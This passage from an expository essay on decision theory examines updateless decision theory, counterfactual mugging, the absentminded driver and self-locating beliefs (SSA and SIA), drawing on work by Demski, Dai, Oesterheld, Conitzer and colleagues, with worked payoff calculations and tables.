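Demski replied that a policy should be judged by the probabilities that define the problem. By that standard, taking Left is a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in its favor, and an agent who finds the bomb is like a gambler complaining after an unlucky throw. He added that a decision problem should specify clearly how agents come to face it. The bomb is then one rare outcome of a larger set-up, and a policy has to deal with the whole set-up.

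MacAskill had anticipated part of this reply and found it absurd. In his example, he once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He said that judging by the prior would mean ordering avocado. Demski answered that the best policy from the prior is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like, which here means hummus. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb case, where the best policy differs from the best act given what the agent can see.

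Another MIRI researcher objected that Guaranteed Payoffs stops people from making good bets. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 or lose $1, but pays only people who would also pay if they lost. The bet is worth 50 cents on average. Someone who follows the principle would refuse to pay after losing, so she can never collect. The example shows that people who can't commit in advance to paying do worse if they follow the principle, but not that someone who has already lost has a reason to pay.

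MacAskill's own solution is to evaluate acts and dispositions separately. He applies this to CDT, but an evidentialist could also say that the right act after tails is to keep the $100, while the right kind of agent to be is one who pays. Oesterheld's first three steps support something close to this. Demski rejects the similar view that act theories and policy theories are answers to different questions. He thinks the best decision procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should produce the best acts. In *Coherent Care*, seven years later, he still argues against simply updating as CDT and EDT do, but deliberately leaves room for some forms of updating.

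### Wei Dai's case and his doubts

Dai's case for UDT does not depend on earlier commitments. A UDT agent sees herself as a computation that may be running in many places. She asks which output, for a given input, leads to the histories of the world she values most. She still considers histories that conflict with what she has seen, so she pays Omega even if she made no commitment beforehand. This fills the gap in Oesterheld's fourth step, but only for someone who already accepts that she should choose what is best across all those histories.

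Dai himself doubts that humans must accept this. Commenting on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he pointed out that UDT assigns value to histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". UDT therefore cannot represent the preferences of someone who cares about herself but not about exact copies of her. If such a person sees the bomb, she may reasonably take Right.

A commenter replied that before opening her eyes, even she would have wanted to commit to Left. Dai, who invented UDT, agreed, but said she could answer that she had made no such commitment and that Right was now rational given her values. He was not sure how to respond, unless such selfish values are somehow mistaken. Oesterheld's argument faces the same difficulty.

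Dai thought the problem was less serious for AI systems, since there seems to be no reason to build one with selfish values of this kind. By 2023 his doubts were broader. In the post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he listed self-regarding values among several unsolved problems and suggested that UDT had done more to show how puzzling decision theory is than to settle anything.

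### Which prior, and what about other agents?

Counterfactual mugging has an obvious earlier state of information, the moment before the coin toss, but other problems lack one. *Doubts about Updatelessness*, a post that grew out of a discussion with Demski, considers a version in which Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin. To be updateless in this version, an agent has to judge her policy from a state in which she had not yet worked out the digit, even though it was already mathematically determined. The post questions whether anyone can be updateless in this full sense.

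Agents also come to think of new possibilities, which their prior could not have assigned probabilities to. *Open-minded updatelessness* extends updatelessness to such agents and finds that two attractive requirements can conflict: that a policy be optimal from the earlier standpoint, and that nobody can exploit it. The post favors keeping the first, even though this sometimes leaves the agent exploitable. It does not explain how the agent should choose her priors.

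For Oesterheld's purposes, the hardest cases involve other agents who are also making commitments. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) argues that updatelessness does not solve the central problems of bargaining. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who will go straight whatever she learns about the other has an advantage, because a sensible opponent will then swerve, but if both drivers adopt this policy, they crash.

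Whether the policy looks good in advance depends on what a driver expects of her opponent. A driver who starts out believing that most opponents give way will commit to going straight, and she will not reconsider when she meets one who does not. A fairer policy, such as yielding only to opponents who share the gains, has the same problem. Soto asks why insisting on one's own idea of fairness should win over the other side, who might instead punish ideas that differ too much from their own.

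Soto also rejects the reply that he has misunderstood updatelessness as a fear of learning. An updateless agent can learn whatever she likes and decide in advance which actions will depend on what she learns. He argues that this decision is itself a gamble made with little information.

The cake machine avoids this because Oesterheld stipulates that the two agents reason identically, so they choose the same weights. Agents who are only loosely correlated might start from different priors and commit to weights that favour themselves. If they were updateless, they would then stick to incompatible bargains.

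### Better by what measure?

Defenders of FDT and UDT often appeal to how well agents fare. In the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's summary, we should regard one-boxing in transparent Newcomb as rational because one-boxers fare better than two-boxers.

Oesterheld doubts that any such comparison can be neutral. In a blog post on performance metrics for decision theories, he wrote that there is no agreed way to tell which theory does better, even on a single problem. He thought it plausible that finding one is "decision theory-complete", meaning probably as hard as settling on a decision theory. Most plausible metrics correspond fairly directly to some plausible theory, so choosing a metric more or less determines which theory comes out ahead.

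Counterfactual mugging bears him out:

| Whose results count | Agents who pay | Agents who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who plays, on average | +$4,950 | $0 |
| Only those who have seen tails | −$100 | $0 |

The first row favours UDT, and the second favours EDT without updatelessness. Demski requires every problem to come with a way of putting agents into it, which means using the first row. Accepting Guaranteed Payoffs means using the second. Both standards are reasonable, but appealing to one cannot persuade someone who holds the other.

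In his 2017 argument, Oesterheld judges the agent by EDT's own standard before she has seen the coin, so he does not need a neutral metric. By that standard, she should commit to paying, but an agent who sees tails before she has committed to anything should keep her $100.

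## Can an evidential agent that updates still follow the best advance policy?

In some problems, an EDT agent who updates on what she observes can still follow the best advance policy, if she has the right beliefs about where she is. She can be unsure which of several decision points she has reached if she forgets things or if a predictor may be simulating her. In forum comments and joint papers, Oesterheld has studied how an EDT agent can handle this uncertainty so that she endorses the policy UDT would choose.

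Her beliefs depend on which of two rules she follows. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) keeps each history's probability and divides it among her instances in that history. The self-indication assumption (SIA) gives more weight to histories that contain more instances of her. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a woman once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. When she wakes, she assigns heads a probability of 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA.

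### Agents without memory

In 2016, Jessica Taylor studied environments in which an agent repeatedly observes something and acts but remembers nothing, so its policy can depend only on its current observation. Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging fit this description if the predictor works by running a copy of the agent.

Taylor proved that in these environments a CDT agent who uses SIA can accept every policy that UDT would choose, meaning that if she expects to follow the policy everywhere else, she sees nothing to gain by departing from it now. If she makes one action slightly more likely after a certain observation, the policy's advance value changes by the sum of the gains at every point where she makes that observation, weighted by how often she expects to be there. She uses the same weights under SIA when she decides what to do. So if she favoured a different action, a small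 shift towards it would improve the policy, which is impossible if the policy was already the best.

By January 2019, Oesterheld had extended the result to EDT with SSA in a comment on Taylor's post. An EDT agent takes her choice to show what she does at every point where she observes the same thing. SSA divides a history's probability among those points, and adding up their contributions restores the full probability. Her choice also can't change the probability that she makes the observation at least once. She therefore ranks her options as she would have in advance, holding fixed what she does after other observations.

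In the discussion of Demski's post *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Oesterheld explained the idea with an example and noted that Rachael Briggs and Wolfgang Schwarz had already made the same point. He and Treutlein had come to it independently.

### The absentminded driver

The example comes from a 1997 paper by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver will come to one or two junctions that look the same, and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. Exiting at the first junction is worth 0, exiting at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. She can't plan to act differently at the two junctions, so her policy is a single probability *p* of continuing.

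| Trip | Probability | Payoff | Junctions reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the first exit | 1 − *p* | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the second exit | *p*(1 − *p*) | 4 | 2 |
| Never exits | *p*² | 1 | 2 |

Before she sets off, her expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

At a junction, an EDT driver who uses SSA splits the probability of each two-junction trip equally between being at the first junction and being at the second. The trip's payoff is the same in either case, so the split doesn't change her expected payoff, which is still 4*p* − 3*p*². She continues with probability 2/3, as UDT recommends.

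If she uses SIA instead, she gives the two-junction trips double weight and divides by the expected number of junctions, 1 + *p*. She then maximises

(8*p* − 6*p*²) / (1 + *p*),

which is highest at *p* ≈ 0.53. That policy earns only about 1.28 per trip. She has counted the correlation twice. EDT already takes her choice to settle what she does at both junctions, and SIA then gives extra weight to the trips that have two. At *p* = 2/3, for example, she thinks there is an 80% chance that this trip includes a second junction, when only 67% of trips do. Because she overestimates her chance of getting past the first exit, she sees too little reason to raise it.

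A CDT driver needs SIA. Suppose she expects to follow the policy *p* = 2/3. SIA tells her that she is at the first junction with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. If she continues from the first junction, her policy will earn her 2 on average from there. Her options now are worth:

- Continue: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6.
- Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

She is indifferent, so she has no reason to depart from the policy. With SSA she would think the first junction more likely and settle on continuing too often:

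| | With SSA | With SIA |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | *p* ≈ 0.67, earns 1.33 | *p* ≈ 0.53, earns 1.28 |
| CDT | *p* ≈ 0.74, earns 1.32 | *p* ≈ 0.67, earns 1.33 |

Conitzer, who has written several papers with Oesterheld, found a similar pattern for CDT in games where the payoffs from separate decisions are added together. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* shows that agents who give the SIA answer in Sleeping Beauty always maximise their expected payout in such games, while those who answer 1/2 sometimes do not. Conitzer did not think this necessarily settled which beliefs are correct.

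Demski suggested that the right beliefs about an agent's location might depend on whether she prefers CDT or EDT. But she might want her beliefs to follow the evidence, whatever effect that has on her decisions. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a later forum post, argues that SIA has its own justification, and that its poor fit with EDT is no argument against it. If so, an EDT driver who accepts SIA must either settle for earning 1.28 or choose her policy in advance.

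Oesterheld does not seem to have been strongly committed to SSA as a theory of belief. Dai asked him whether splitting up the probabilities and then adding them together again had any significance. Oesterheld answered that he did it only to produce a version of EDT with beliefs about one's location, as people traditionally expect, and that he thought it was nonsense mathematically.

### Policies an agent can get stuck with

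Agents can also accept policies that are far from the best. Dai gave an example in which the first exit is worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2, so the driver should always continue. But suppose she is a CDT agent with SIA who expects to exit at every junction. She is then sure she is at the first one. If she continued, she would exit at the second and get 0, so she exits now and gets 1. She would even accept continuing with probability 1/4, which is the worst policy available and earns 0.875 on average.

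An EDT driver with SSA avoids this trap, because she treats a decision to continue as a decision to continue at both junctions. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a general version of this ordering in 2022, in a paper that is probably the draft on choice and self-locating beliefs that Oesterheld had announced that February. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, restate the result:

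- EDT with SSA accepts every policy that is ex ante optimal, meaning best in expectation before the problem begins.
- CDT with SIA accepts every policy that EDT with SSA accepts.

Neither statement holds in reverse. In one of their games, the player chooses among L, C and R, possibly twice without remembering the first time, and may later choose between X and Y. Her expected payoff is 5*lrx* + *ry*, where each lowercase letter is the probability of the matching action.

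| Policy | Expected payoff | CDT with SIA | EDT with SSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | Accepts | Rejects |
| Always R, then Y | 1 | Accepts | Accepts |
| L or R with equal chance, then X | 1.25 | Accepts | Accepts |

To win the 5, the player must choose L once and R once. Someone who always chooses C can't do that by changing one action, so the CDT agent stays with C. The EDT agent considers changing her choice on both occasions and switches to a mixture of L and R. But she can get stuck at the second policy. R is her best first choice as long as she plans to play Y, and X gains her nothing as long as she always plays R. To reach 1.25, she would have to change both parts of her plan at once.

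Tewolde and colleagues compare the EDT agent to a team with one member for each observation, all sharing the same goal. The policies EDT accepts are exactly those that no member could improve by changing only her own part. Such a team can still settle on an inferior plan if nobody coordinates it. *Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, makes the reverse comparison, listing team games among its examples of imperfect recall.

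The better policies are also harder to find. Finding the ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that finds it quickly in every game. Tewolde and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method finds even a good approximation in every game. When there is a single observation, EDT with SSA accepts only optimal policies, so finding a policy it accepts is hard too.

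CDT with SIA is a weaker requirement. It allows any policy that no small change would improve to first order, so an algorithm can look for one by repeatedly adjusting the policy in the direction that raises its value. The problem is still hard in the worst case. It belongs to the class CLS (continuous local search), whose problems are probably easier than NP-hard ones, at least in games where one can easily work out a minimum for how often the player reaches any decision she reaches at all. In games where the player never faces the same observation twice in one history, EDT and CDT allow the same policies and are equally hard to follow.

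### When different observations are linked

Oesterheld's result assumes that an agent's choice is evidence only about what she does when she observes exactly the same thing. EDT does not justify this restriction, because she will probably act the same way in two situations that differ only in an irrelevant detail. Oesterheld acknowledged in a further comment that his result fails when her choice in one situation is also evidence about her choice in a similar one, as Conitzer had shown in 2015 with a variant of Sleeping Beauty.

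In one setup of the variant, experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty twice, making her forget the first waking. If the coin lands tails, she wakes once in a white room and once in a black one. If it lands heads, one room is grey and the other is either white or black, with equal chance. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she may take a bet that loses $24 on heads and wins $9 on tails. The white and black rooms differ only in colour, so she expects to decide the same way in both.

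In advance, she would plan to refuse. Always betting is worth

1/2 × (−$24) + 1/2 × $18 = −$3.

Now she wakes in a white room. She was certain to see white at some point if the coin landed tails, but had only an even chance of it on heads, so she now gives heads a probability of 1/3. She also reasons that if she takes the bet here, she takes it in the black room too:

1/3 × (−$24) + 2/3 × $18 = $4.

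So she bets. SSA and SIA give the same answer here, so switching between them doesn't help. A bookmaker can also turn the mistake into a certain loss by offering her an additional bet on Sunday, before the experiment. She wins $22 from this bet on heads and loses $20 on tails, so she values it at $1. If she takes both bets, she ends up $2 poorer however the coin lands.

Oesterheld proposed a fix in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, an October 2017 post on his blog that Treutlein shared on the AI Alignment Forum the next month. Roughly, the agent should identify with every object in the world that is perfectly correlated with her. He had reached this idea independently of Conitzer's example, while working on how an agent should find herself in a model of the world.

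Under this rule, Beauty should allow that she might be the person in the white room or the person in the black one, and stop treating the colour as evidence about the coin. One of these people exists whether the coin landed heads or tails, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. The bet is again worth −$3, and she refuses it.

This works only if the correlation is perfect. Suppose instead that betting in the white room raises the probability that she bets in the black room by an amount *d*. If she still treats the colour as evidence, betting is worth 6*d* − 2 dollars more than refusing, so she bets whenever *d* is above 1/3. The problem can therefore arise even when the two decisions are far from perfectly correlated. Ignoring the link also leads her to refuse, but then she disregards evidence that she should use under EDT.

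On a related point, Dai told Oesterheld that he thought ruling out histories that conflict with the current observation was useless at best, and at worst stopped agents with different observations from coordinating. If the agent skipped that step and had more realistic beliefs about what her other instances would do, she would come close to following UDT.

Oesterheld agreed that his version did not coordinate well across observations, and said he saw no good way to do so within EDT. An agent may prefer different policies after different observations, so he thought it needed the ex ante perspective to have consistent preferences over whole policies. This supports updatelessness more directly than his 2023 remark that judging from an earlier perspective is debatable.

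### Could this be the simulation?

Uncertainty about location can also change what an agent does in counterfactual mugging, where an EDT agent who is sure the coin landed tails keeps her $100. Suppose Omega predicts her by simulating someone who sees tails and is asked to pay. Treutlein points out that the simulation would be useless if the person in it could tell she was being simulated. So when the agent sees tails, she can't be sure that she is the real agent.

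If Omega runs the simulation only when the coin lands heads, exactly one instance of her sees tails whichever way the coin lands. She is the simulation if it landed heads and the real agent if it landed tails. Seeing tails therefore gives her no evidence about the coin, so paying is worth $4,950 on average, just as it was in advance.

She pays, but she decides using only her present beliefs, so she is not updateless. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski explains that such an agent can update on an observation and still have "rational doubt in it". Even a small doubt can be enough for an agent to pay. A CDT agent, for example, pays if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 101 chance that she is the simulation.

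The argument depends on how Omega makes its prediction. If Omega studies her past behaviour without simulating her, there may be no other agent she could be. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that even in this case she should perhaps identify with the prediction, since it always matches what she does. This is close to the rule in the 2017 blog post, and just as open to dispute.

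The simulated agent must also care about what happens outside the simulation, because she will never receive the $10,000 herself. An agent who values only money that she will hold has no reason to pay, whether she is real or simulated. Cooper and colleagues give the agent one utility function over final outcomes, so all her instances want the same things. Selfish agents are a problem here for much the same reason that Dai thought they were a problem for UDT.

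The 2024 paper examines how well CDT does with this approach. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a CDT agent who thinks she has an even chance of being the simulation expects to gain $499,500 by taking one box. If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, she can suppose that it simulates her half the time and otherwise fills the box at random. Under SIA, her chance of being the simulation is then 1/3, which is still easily high enough for her to take one box.

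The paper's harder example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, forgetting the first decision, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Her probability of cooperating is a function of Dorothea's. Dorothea can reproduce one such function by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea before each decision and follows the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so under SIA, Dorothea assigns probability 6/7 to being a simulation.

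With these beliefs, a CDT agent finds it acceptable to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, which is the best policy. But she also finds it acceptable to always defect, or to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy. As in Dai's example, the right beliefs make the best policy acceptable but don't ensure that she chooses it.

Simulations can reproduce only some kinds of dependence exactly, but Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any dependence that varies continuously with the agent's policy. If the dependence varies smoothly, some beliefs make the best policy acceptable to CDT without any approximation. The method can fail if the dependence jumps, for instance if a predictor rewards only one exact probability of cooperating. In some of these problems, no reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs makes the best advance policy acceptable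 to a CDT agent.
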